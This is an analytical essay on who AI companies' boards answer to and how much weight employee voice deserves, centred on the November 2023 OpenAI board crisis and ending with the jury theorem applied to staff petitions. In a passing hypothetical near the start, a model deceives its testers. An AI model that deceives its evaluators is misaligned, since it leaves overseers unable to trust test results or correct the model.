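# Employee voice and board accountability in AI companies

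## Who a company's board answers to, and where employees stand

A company's board of directors has final legal authority over it, including the power to hire and dismiss the chief executive. In an ordinary business, the directors work for the shareholders, who elect them. Some of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are set up differently. Their founders believed the technology could badly hurt people who own no part of the company, so they gave the directors, or trustees who choose the directors, the job of protecting the public as well as the investors. These companies also depend on a small number of researchers and engineers who are hard to replace, often hold shares, and tend to have firm opinions about what their employer should do. The ways staff try to change a company's decisions from inside are usually called employee voice. People disagree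 about how much weight a board of this kind should give it. Some think the board should answer to what its workforce wants, while others think its safety commitments must hold even when most of the workforce opposes them.

A company has to settle who its board answers to before anybody knows which disputes will come. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a nonprofit parent whose board includes a Safety and Security Committee that can stop the release of a new product, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported when Delaware's attorney general let the arrangement go ahead. Suppose the committee blocks a launch because it finds the test results alarming, and nine in ten of the staff sign a letter that calls the tests overcautious and demands the release. Now suppose instead that the committee lets the launch proceed, and nine in ten of the staff sign a letter asking for a halt because they have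 watched the model deceive its testers. A board that must obey its staff would have to grant both requests, even though many people would want it to grant only the second.

### What a board does, and how others can hold it to account

Most of the American company law relevant here is Delaware's. OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated there, as are 67.7% of Fortune 500 companies, according to the State of Delaware's *Facts and Myths*. *The Delaware Way*, an official state guide, describes the board's work as setting long-term plans, overseeing them, and hiring and firing senior executives. Directors owe the company fiduciary duties of loyalty and care. The duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own interests ahead of the company's or to break the law for the sake of profit. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide and to read critically what managers give them,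 though courts usually step in only for gross negligence.

Whether such a duty binds in practice depends on who can act when a director neglects it. Accountability means answering to someone who can demand reasons and impose a consequence. In company law, it consists of the powers to remove directors, demand their reasons, and take them to court. One group may hold all three powers, or several groups may each hold some.

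### The ordinary corporation

In an ordinary Delaware corporation, only the shareholders elect and remove directors. They vote every year, by default with one vote per share, under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*. Holders of a majority of the votes can also remove a director between elections without cause, unless the board's members serve staggered terms, according to the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*. A company's charter can instead give one class of shares the right to fill certain board seats, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. The unusual boards at OpenAI and Anthropic both depend on this option.

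To learn the board's reasons, a shareholder can demand the minutes of its meetings and the papers the directors were given. The shareholder must make the demand under oath, describe the documents with some precision, and have a purpose related to being a shareholder. If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, the shareholder can go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court.

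A shareholder who thinks the directors have harmed the company can sue them on its behalf, which is called a derivative suit. H2O's *DGCL § 327*, part of an open legal casebook, notes that any number of shares is enough, as long as the plaintiff held them when the wrong took place. FindLaw's *Stockholder's derivative action; allegation of stock ownership*, which reproduces the statute, shows one exception, for people who received the shares later by operation of law. In 2008 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a ruling that a director cannot bring a derivative suit in that capacity. So a lone dissenting director who thinks a release is reckless can read every relevant document, vote against it and resign, but cannot sue the other directors on the company's behalf without owning shares.

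A shareholder who sues faces the business judgment rule. If most of the directors had no conflicting interest, informed themselves and acted in good faith, judges will not ask whether the decision was wise, even if it turned out badly. An ordinary board that has read a model's test results is therefore fairly safe whether it blocks the model or releases it, provided it can connect its choice with the long-run good of the shareholders. The directors at real risk are those who never read the results or who stood to gain personally.

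*Back to Basics* (Will, 2026), written by a judge of the Court of Chancery, defends this arrangement. It argues that directors may look after the interests of staff, customers and the environment only as a means of eventually benefiting shareholders. Will's reason is that accountability needs a focus. If directors could excuse a loss to shareholders by pointing to the environment, and a harm to employees by pointing to customers, they could excuse anything, and such a board "becomes accountable to no one". This is a strong argument for giving a board a single focus, but a weaker one for making that focus the shareholders, since a board with a single public purpose would be just as focused. Will relies on other law, such as environmental, labour and consumer law, to protect everyone else, so their protection depends on how well that law covers the danger in question.

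### The public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, its directors must balance that benefit, the shareholders' financial interests, and the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Those people presumably include employees. But directors owe no duty under the statute to the people affected, or to anyone with an interest in the public benefit. They meet their obligation to balance these interests if their decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

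Shareholders keep the power to elect and remove directors. At least every two years, they also receive a report on how the company has promoted its public benefit, which the company can keep from the public unless its charter provides otherwise. But they have less power to sue over how directors balance competing interests. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review* of 2025, describes a sale of OpenAI employees' shares in early 2024 that valued the company at $80 billion. In an unlisted benefit corporation of that size, plaintiffs would need shares worth $1.6 billion. After a stock market listing, they would need only $2 million worth, which a few long-serving engineers could reach by pooling their shares.

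A benefit corporation's board can give up revenue for safety without the argument an ordinary board needs, that shareholders will eventually gain in some way. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports a view among scholars that the form is still close to redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects an ordinary board that takes other people's interests into account. That seems a little too dismissive. The form gives useful legal cover to directors who want to block a release, though it gives staff nothing they can enforce if they want a halt and the directors refuse. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an article published before OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, noted that no court had yet held a Delaware benefit corporation liable for failing to pursue its mission.

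### The nonprofit

A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duty to its stated purpose. Some nonprofits have members who elect the board. In the others, the directors typically choose their own successors, and nobody outside can vote them out. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the right to sue usually belongs to the directors and the state's attorney general, and Delaware does not give it to donors. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, still got a suit over the company's change of course before a jury, which rejected it in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

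On paper this duty is stricter than a benefit corporation's, because the directors have no investors' returns to balance against the purpose. The campaign Not For Private Gain relied heavily on this point in a 2025 letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware about OpenAI's plans. It argued that under the old structure the mission came ahead of every commercial interest, and that those two officials could enforce it. But enforcement depends on public officials who have many other charities to watch. The Delaware Attorney General (2025) obtained commitments on safety and control from OpenAI that year, when the company wanted her not to object to a transaction. An attorney general has less leverage when a board makes a release decision that some of the company's staff think reckless.

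### How the main AI companies fit

OpenAI is now a public benefit corporation. Under an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), only its nonprofit parent can appoint its directors, for as long as the nonprofit keeps a special class of stock. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no company stock, elects a majority of its board. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary Delaware corporation whose two founders hold about half of the votes through special shares. Microsoft, an ordinary Washington State corporation, has no controlling shareholder. Meta is also an ordinary corporation, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds a majority of the votes.

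OpenAI's nonprofit directors and Anthropic's trustees may be called mission guardians, because they can put their company's public mission above its investors' wishes and those investors did not choose them. Employees did not choose them either.

### Where employees stand

An employee of an American company cannot, as an employee, vote on its directors, inspect the board's minutes, or sue the directors for neglecting the company or its mission. Employees can sue over their own wages or dismissal, but those suits enforce their contracts and labour law rather than address how the board governs the company.

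An engineer who owns voting shares has the same rights as any other holder of those shares, though an option to buy shares carries no vote until the engineer uses it. The engineer holds these rights as an investor, so one who demands the board's papers to find out whether a model is dangerous has to explain how that relates to being a shareholder. A nonprofit has no shares, so its employees cannot gain rights this way.

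British law goes somewhat further. Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to promote the success of the company for the benefit of its shareholders and to "have regard to" other matters, including the interests of employees. Employees cannot enforce this duty themselves. A shareholder can try to enforce it on the company's behalf but needs the court's permission, and a board is probably safe if its minutes record that it considered employees' interests. Under the governance code for listed British companies, the board should also have a regular way to hear from its workforce, such as an advisory panel or a director drawn from the staff, or explain what it does instead. South Africa allows trade unions to sue on a company's behalf. The exclusion of employees in American law is therefore a choice, and other countries with the same basic idea of a company have made slightly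 different ones.

Duties of the British kind concern employees' interests, though, while the disputes in AI companies are mostly about employees' opinions. A board could carefully weigh what a delayed release would do to salaries and share values without asking any employee whether the model seemed safe. Anyone who thinks boards should listen to staff about safety therefore needs a reason other than staff welfare. One possible reason is that employees know things the directors do not, and another is that people have a right to a say in what they make.

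### Influence without legal power

Staff still influence boards, and the economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of how in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who think an organisation is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Exit is simple, but if staff leave without explanation, managers learn only that something is wrong. Voice takes more effort and nerve, but it lets staff explain the problem.

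Hirschman saw that exit and voice affect each other. Where leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. But managers also take a complaint more seriously when they know the person complaining could leave. Both effects plausibly operate in AI companies. Skilled developers can find another job quickly, so their threats to leave are credible. And if the employees most worried about safety resign early, those left to sign the next petition will be less worried, as a group, than the original workforce.

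In practice, employee influence takes six main forms. The mildest is advice, such as a safety team's report, which directors can act on or ignore. Advice has legal effect because the Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on what employees report within their own field, so a board that heeds its safety team's warning can cite that advice in its defence. Another form is the petition, which shows directors how many people hold a view and often attracts publicity, but usually explains little about why they hold it.

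Employees who disagree with a board can put pressure on it by threatening to leave. The amount of pressure depends on how many would go, how fast the company could replace them, and whether another employer is ready to hire them. Most companies can survive the loss of a few researchers, but when most of the workforce threatens to leave, the directors have to consider whether the company could continue without them.

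Owning shares can give employees votes. Anthropic's charter of May 2024 gave one seat on a board of five to the common stockholders, who are typically founders and employees. Ownership also changes what staff want, since an engineer with a large holding may lose money when a release is delayed. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* coins the word superstakeholder for an employee or supplier who is indispensable to the company and holds a large stake in its future profits. The chapter treats superstakeholders as a bigger threat to a safety mission than ordinary investors, because the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic built defences against investors and then gave shares to their staff. It describes its application of this argument to events at OpenAI as speculation, and employees with a financial motive may still be sincere in their opinions.

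Under elected representation, employees choose people to represent them on the company's board or on a works council. Under codetermination laws in Germany and several other countries, employees elect some of the board's directors. A works council is a separate elected body with rights to information and consultation, and sometimes a right to block a decision.

Whistleblowing means that a current or former worker reports wrongdoing or danger to the board, a regulator or the public. One person with documents can be enough, even without colleagues' support, because the report may reach someone who already has the legal power to act, such as an attorney general or a large shareholder, and lacked only a reason to use it.

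### Consulting, representing and obeying

Arguments about employee voice often shift between demands of very different strength. A board consults staff when it hears them before deciding, and it may give them reasons afterwards, but it can still decide against them. It represents staff when it lets someone they choose take part in the decision, usually with a vote, though the other members can outvote that person. It obeys staff when it does what they want because they want it.

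In the case of the blocked release, a duty to consult would make the committee listen to the staff's objections to its tests, which might be good objections, but would still let it keep the block. A staff representative might change the result of a close vote. Only a duty to obey the staff would release the model against the committee's settled judgement. When staff want to halt a launch, consultation puts their warning before the directors, but again only a duty to obey is certain to stop the launch. Evidence of how much the staff know about a model is therefore a reason to consult them, but does not yet show that anyone should obey them. Likewise, someone who thinks it reckless to let a majority overrule a safety decision has so far no reason to object to hearing the majority's views.

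Employee representation on a board is also weaker in law than it sounds, because a Delaware director owes loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders, no matter who elected her. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* similarly argues that the nonprofit's power to fire the benefit corporation's directors does not change their legal duties while they are in office. A director elected by staff would be in the same position, although she would probably keep in mind that they could remove her.

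A board can give in to its employees even when they have no right to be heard. OpenAI's employees had no vote on the nonprofit board that dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. They threatened to leave together for Microsoft, and within days Altman had returned and most of the directors who dismissed him had left.

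## The 2023 OpenAI crisis, when staff overturned a board decision

The directors who dismissed Altman had about as much legal independence as founders know how to give a board. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, benefits all of humanity. Donations did not cover its computing costs, so in 2019 the nonprofit created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. Investors in this "capped-profit" company could earn at most a fixed multiple of their investment, 100 times for the earliest investors, and any profit beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, put in $10 billion in 2023 but had no seat on the board.

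The nonprofit's directors controlled the company, chose their own successors and owed their duty to the mission. In the notice announcing Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit as the governing body for everything OpenAI did, and said that most of its directors were independent and that the independent directors held no equity. Many staff, by contrast, held units that entitled them to a share of the company's future profits, which gave them a financial interest in its growth that the independent directors, by design, did not have.

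In early November 2023 the board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three outsiders. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer website Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner studied AI policy at Georgetown University. Three other directors had left earlier that year, and the remaining members could not agree on replacements, according to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*, published the week after the crisis. Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had thought it unfeasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. He needed four of the six votes, which meant his own and those of all three outsiders.

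Much of the case against Altman came from inside the company. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote at the outsiders' request, which accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three outsiders, in a form that would disappear, because he feared a leak and thought Altman would find a way to suppress the matter if he heard of it.

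### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. Field reports this in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, which is based on exhibits and testimony from Musk's case. Platformer reported that the directors hurried because they expected Altman to use every resource he had to stop them.

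The board told Sam Altman and the public on Friday, 17 November 2023, that it was removing him as chief executive. It said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but it gave no examples. The board also removed Greg Brockman as chair. It expected him to stay on as president, but he resigned that day.

Over the weekend, hundreds of employees posted hearts online in support of Altman, many with the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people". McCauley later testified that the directors were hearing of phone calls in which Altman and Brockman told staff there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman's side at first demanded that he return and the whole board resign. D'Angelo looked for an arrangement the other directors might accept, but Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told him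 it would not work.

The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever recalled that he was very unhappy with the idea, that the other directors were much more open to it, and that practical obstacles on Anthropic's side ended the talks almost immediately.

Murati, whom the board had just promoted, took Altman's side and moved to rehire him. On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming site Twitch, and said they stood by Altman's dismissal as "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Around 2:30 a.m., Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going well or badly. She replied that they were going very badly and that the directors had told her all their reasons why he could not be chief executive.

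Within hours Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. Most of OpenAI's staff then signed an open letter to the board. They wrote that the way it had removed the two men had "jeopardized all of this work and undermined our mission and company". They complained that the directors had never given the managers written evidence, had negotiated in bad faith, and had replaced Murati within two days against the company's interests. They demanded that every director resign after appointing two new lead independent directors and reinstating Altman and Brockman. They suggested appointing Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter's board, and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had sat on OpenAI's own board until that summer. If the board refused, the signatories "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft group. They said Microsoft had promised every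 OpenAI employee a job there. That day, Fortune (2023) described the threat as mass defection and called Microsoft "clearly the power player here".

About 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed the letter when it first appeared on Monday morning. The count passed 700 that night and ended above 750. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever also signed. Three days earlier he had told Altman of his dismissal, and now he wrote that he deeply regretted his part in it. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that he was threatening to quit unless the board resigned.

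After Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could still outvote him three to one, because Altman and Brockman had already lost their board seats. The three held out through Monday and most of Tuesday. By then Shear, their new chief executive, was also pressing them. He threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a report from the time on the change of leadership.

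The two sides reached a settlement late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him, and the three were to choose up to six more directors. The new board promised an independent investigation. Platformer pointed out that Altman ended up with less than he had on the morning of his dismissal and less than his side had first demanded. The staff did not get everything in their letter either, since D'Angelo, one of the directors they called incompetent, kept his seat.

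### The remark about destroying the company

The staff wrote in their letter that the board had told OpenAI's managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This reported remark attracted particular attention. It sounded fanatical to many outsiders and probably hardened opinion among employees, who had their work and savings tied up in the company.

The directors seem to have told the executives something very close to this. Sutskever, who was in the room, recalled in his 2025 deposition that the executives argued OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent, and Sutskever thought she had put it even more directly. Asked for his own view, he said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that at that moment his answer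 was "definitely" no.

Toner's later explanation was mainly about the law. In her first interview after the crisis, which Robison (2023) covered in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, she said a company lawyer had pressed the directors to resign at once, warning that they would breach their fiduciary duties if OpenAI fell apart. She considered this an intimidation tactic, and held that a nonprofit's directors have a duty to its mission, which comes before the survival of any company it owns. She also said the board had wanted to be able to supervise OpenAI properly, not to wreck it or even slow down its work.

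Toner had a strong legal position, because a nonprofit's directors may close a subsidiary that works against its purpose. OpenAI's 2018 charter went surprisingly far in this direction, committing the organisation to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. People who join an organisation that makes such a promise have little reason to be shocked that its directors do not treat the company's survival as paramount.

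But the remark was much weaker as a judgement about that weekend. Closing a dangerous company protects the public only if the dangerous work stops or moves somewhere safer. By Monday morning it looked likely that OpenAI's researchers would carry on with the same work at Microsoft, an ordinary corporation with a licence to much of OpenAI's technology and nobody charged with guarding a mission. The directors would then have kept control of a nonprofit with very little left to govern. A merger with Anthropic might have answered this objection, but it had already fallen through, and the staff probably would not have gone along with it.

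### Why the board gave way

The three directors faced several pressures at once. It is hard to say how much each contributed, though the order of events helps a little.

Altman's popularity alone did not sway the directors, who saw the hearts and slogans supporting him all weekend and still appointed Shear. On Sunday night Altman asked Murati whether he should send the board the staff's letter. She told him it would not matter, because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted him away from AGI. Murati had sided with Altman by then, so her account may be unfair to the directors, but it fits what they did over the next day and a half.

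By Monday, Microsoft's offer had strengthened the staff's threat to leave in two ways. First, engineers would not lose their team by resigning, because they could move with 700 colleagues and keep most of what made the job worthwhile. Second, Microsoft publicly promised to match their pay. Until then the threat had been somewhat doubtful, because resigning would have put at risk the units whose value employees wanted to save. Staff could also have gone to other employers, and Murati asked Nadella that Monday for a public show of support so that researchers would not drift away to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk. But scattering to different employers would have damaged Altman's side as well as the board's, so the staff had much bargaining power only if they could leave for the same place.

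Nadella testified in 2026 that he made the offer to prevent what California Insider called "the wholesale implosion of OpenAI" and the loss of Microsoft's investment. He denied having demanded Altman's return, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). But Fortune (2023) reported days after the settlement that investors led by Microsoft had pushed for Altman's reinstatement and the new board. Nadella acknowledged in court that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors who would join if Altman returned. They vetoed at least two, and one of the 14 later became a director, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Nadella described all this as suggestions, but a board would find it difficult to ignore suggestions from OpenAI's main source of money and computing power, which was also preparing to hire its entire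 staff.

Nobody can be sure the staff would have left, since they had written only that they "may choose" to resign. The following month, Business Insider reported, citing unnamed employees, that hardly anyone wanted to work at Microsoft and that some people had signed under pressure from colleagues. If so, the threat was partly a bluff, but the directors could not safely test it, because losing even a third of the staff would have put the company in serious trouble.

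Employees also had money at stake. A tender offer, an arranged sale in which staff of a private company can sell their shares to investors, was due within weeks. It valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation at the start of the year, and would have been worth millions of dollars to some employees. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and his return saved it. Some staff therefore had a strong financial motive to sign, but because nearly everyone signed, we cannot judge its influence by comparing those who stood to make a fortune with those who had joined too recently to sell any shares. The tender offer also doesn't explain why the pressure peaked on Monday, since the sale had been at risk since Friday.

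Toner gave her own explanation on a podcast in May 2024. She thought the staff had been led to believe that the only alternative to Altman's immediate return with a new board was the destruction of the company. In her account, some wanted to keep the money from the tender offer, others loved their team or needed the job, and many were afraid to cross Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Toner was not a neutral witness, since these employees had demanded her resignation. Still, her account is fairly generous to them, because it does not require most of them to have been greedy or foolish.

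The directors' silence probably did them the most harm, and it was the one pressure they could largely control. Platformer concluded that "in the end their silence doomed them". Employees heard the board accuse Altman, a leader they admired, of dishonesty without giving a single example, and then heard his side from him directly. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about what Altman had failed to be candid about. Even Shear, whom the directors had appointed, could not get the evidence from them.

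The directors stayed silent partly because the examples would have exposed Murati. Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the directors could make the decision look legitimate, but would not tell her own team that her complaints had contributed to it. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see which way the wind was blowing and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner's account of why the plan failed is persuasive, but the directors were responsible for the plan. They made a public accusation based largely on Murati's evidence and put her in charge of the company, apparently without finding out whether she would stand by what she had told them.

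The directors had also misjudged the staff. Sutskever, who had worked with them for years, said under oath that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal. The outside directors knew the staff far less well, and there is no sign that any of the four directors who voted to remove Altman tried to gauge employees' views before acting. Doing so would have risked a leak to Altman, which the secrecy was meant to prevent.

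### What the investigation and the trial added

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the promised investigation, overseen by a committee of Taylor and Summers. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. After conducting dozens of interviews and reviewing more than 30,000 documents, the firm concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman rather than to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also criticised the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

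Both sides could cite the finding that the old directors had not abused their power but had used it badly. OpenAI, which Altman was again running, released only a summary of the report. The two directors who oversaw the work owed their seats to the settlement that brought him back, though Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

Toner and McCauley defended their decision in *The Economist* in May 2024. They wrote that senior leaders had brought grave concerns about Altman to the board, and that OpenAI's experience had convinced them that companies like it cannot reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit. In the podcast interview that same week, Toner added that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Taylor and Summers replied in *The Economist* that they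 did not accept these claims. They cited the WilmerHale review, described Altman as "highly forthcoming" with them, and argued that ChatGPT had been a research project built on a model already available for more than eight months.

The last point is fair about the risk of ChatGPT itself, but it does not really answer Toner's complaint that a board charged with overseeing a company heard about its most important product from strangers. In her deposition, played to the jury in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, she repeated the claim and added that she was "used to the board not being ... informed about things", the Daily Journal reported. She attributed the board's decision to "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than to any single cause. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports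 that he rejected this description on the witness stand.

The trial gave the directors' distrust of Altman much more support than the public had seen in 2023. McCauley testified that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She discussed an episode involving Toner, who had published a paper mildly critical of OpenAI's approach to safety. Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner off the board, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Murati, who by then ran her own company, said under oath that Altman had told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). These witnesses had quarrelled with Altman, and some now compete with him. But Murati had sent him written complaints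 about his management in September 2022, long before she had a rival company or the lawsuit began.

The trial also showed how little the directors had checked. Sutskever conceded that he had relied on Murati for much of the memo and had not spoken to several people it named as witnesses, because it had not occurred to him to do so. One of the memo's more serious allegations was that Altman had tried to release GPT-4 Turbo without a review by the company's deployment safety board. Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through that review, though he had thought he knew at the time because of what Murati had told him. He called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

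David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert witness, testified that a nonprofit board with OpenAI's mission could not tolerate a chief executive who skipped a safety review and lied about it, even if the model turned out to be harmless. He said he was assuming that the facts were as Musk's side alleged. If they were, the directors had an excellent safety reason to dismiss Altman. Yet there is no indication that they had established those facts when they dismissed him, and they told the staff nothing about them.

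Other evidence points to ordinary office politics. According to *Why Sam Altman was fired*, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, told Nadella in an email during the crisis that the trouble came largely from competition for computing hardware and from bruised egos. Murati called her own concerns "completely management related". Toner and McCauley would presumably answer that management and safety are hard to separate in a company like OpenAI. A part-time board cannot test a model itself and depends on what the chief executive reports, so it cannot judge safety if it cannot believe the chief executive. This is the best argument for what the board did, and it holds even without a scandal about any particular model.

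The jury's verdict against Musk was advisory, but the judge adopted it, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Musk's claims were about his donations and OpenAI's shift toward profit, so the verdict did not settle whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

### Rescue or defeat

On one view, the staff rescued OpenAI from a careless board. Four directors, one of whom soon recanted, removed a successful chief executive on evidence they had barely checked, explained themselves to nobody, and then seemed ready to let the company collapse. The staff held them to account, which no shareholder or member could do. Sutskever's explanation for signing supports this view. "I felt that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he testified, according to the Observer, and he called his change of side a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt.

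This view holds only if the danger to the company came from the board's conduct, and that is only partly true. Some customers and investors might have left in any case, but the collapse everyone feared on Monday was mainly the departure of the staff, which the staff themselves were threatening. By withdrawing that threat, they did not quite rescue the company. Defenders can reasonably reply that employees are free to leave a badly run company, and that warning the board first is more considerate than resigning without notice. But this makes the letter an exercise of bargaining power, and having that power does not show that the staff were right.

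The view also depends on the staff having known something relevant to whether Altman should stay. They knew a great deal about the company and about him as a leader, but they had not seen the memo, and their letter did not address the accusation that he had misled the board, which most employees were in no position to judge. They were able to judge the board's process, and later evidence mostly supports their judgment of it.

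*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes the opposing view, that the staff and an investor defeated the one body meant to restrain the company. The chapter describes Microsoft as an "investor-supplier" that joined an irreplaceable workforce to reinstate Altman, and treats the episode as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments. This view is right only if the directors had adequate grounds for removing Altman and the pressure that overcame them had little to do with the merits. The trial testimony makes the first condition more plausible than it looked in 2023. The tender offer and Microsoft's role in choosing directors give some support to the second, because they weigh against the belief that the staff simply had the better argument.

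Sutskever's and Murati's actions are especially hard to reconcile with the account of the crisis as a rescue. They supplied most of the case against Altman, yet both signed the letter demanding his return. Neither withdrew the criticisms, and Sutskever stood by his part in the dismissal when he testified in 2026. If two of the best-informed signatories could sign while still believing that Altman had been dishonest, the other 750 or so signatures are very weak evidence of whether he was.

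The staff overturned a choice about who should lead OpenAI. The directors were not blocking a model, and Toner herself denied that they wanted to slow the company down. Describing the crisis as a defeat therefore wrongly suggests that the board was protecting the public from a dangerous decision. It is quite possible that fewer employees would have signed a letter opposing a finding that a system was unsafe, particularly if the board had published the test results.

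The reversal removed some of the restraint on the company. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. But D'Angelo's continued presence on the board and the investigation were real concessions, and for a few months Altman had no vote on the board that supervised him. He regained his seat in March 2024, when OpenAI published the WilmerHale summary and added three new directors. The nonprofit also kept its legal control of the company, at least until the 2025 restructuring changed the terms.

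## Whether a staff majority is good evidence about safety

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed the November 2023 letter demanding that the directors resign. A board can learn something about safety from the size of a majority only under fairly demanding conditions, and AI companies meet some of those conditions much better than others.

### What a signature records

An engineer may want a model released because she thinks it is safe, but she may also want to beat a rival, finish two years of work or sell her shares at a better price. If she has grounds for thinking the model safe, directors who found it dangerous should look again at their tests, but her other motives give them no reason to do so. Petitions usually don't separate these motives from beliefs about safety. Whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon is a factual question, and some employees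 may be able to answer it better than the board. Whether to release the model also depends on how much risk is acceptable and who will bear it, which technical knowledge cannot settle. A board would probably learn more from its employees by asking each of them to estimate the chance of a particular harm than by asking what the board should do.

A petition also differs from a secret ballot, in which every employee can choose yes or no, nobody can reward or punish the choice, and the result shows how many people were opposed. A petition counts only supporters, and someone who did not sign may disagree, may not care, or may have been on holiday. If the list is open, colleagues and managers can also see who signed it.

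### The jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting large majorities is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority between two answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of picking the correct answer, and that the voters are independent, so one person's mistake does not make anyone else's more likely. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% if each voter's chance is above 50%, and 0% if it is below.

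If 700 people vote independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, only slightly better than a coin toss, the majority will be right about 99.6% of the time. On average 385 of them will be right, and a correct majority needs 351. The number of correct votes has a standard deviation of √(700 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 13, so the majority fails only when the count falls more than two and a half standard deviations below average.

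If each voter is instead right 45% of the time, the same 700 people produce a correct majority in fewer than one case in 200. A bias too small to notice in a single employee is therefore enough to make the majority almost useless as evidence, and harmful if the board trusts it.

Suppose all 700 employees take their opinion from one source, such as a message from the chief executive, and the source is right 55% of the time. They will vote unanimously and be right 55% of the time. Their unanimous vote is much weaker evidence than a split of 385 to 315 among independent voters, although a board would find it more impressive.

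Most real groups fall somewhere between full independence and copying, and even a little copying makes the majority much less reliable. Suppose the correlation between any two voters' errors is 0.1, where 0 means independence and 1 means that everyone errs together. The 700 votes then carry about as much information as ten independent votes (700 / (1 + 699 × 0.1)), and the majority is right only about 62% of the time. Adding another thousand voters with the same correlation would barely improve its accuracy.

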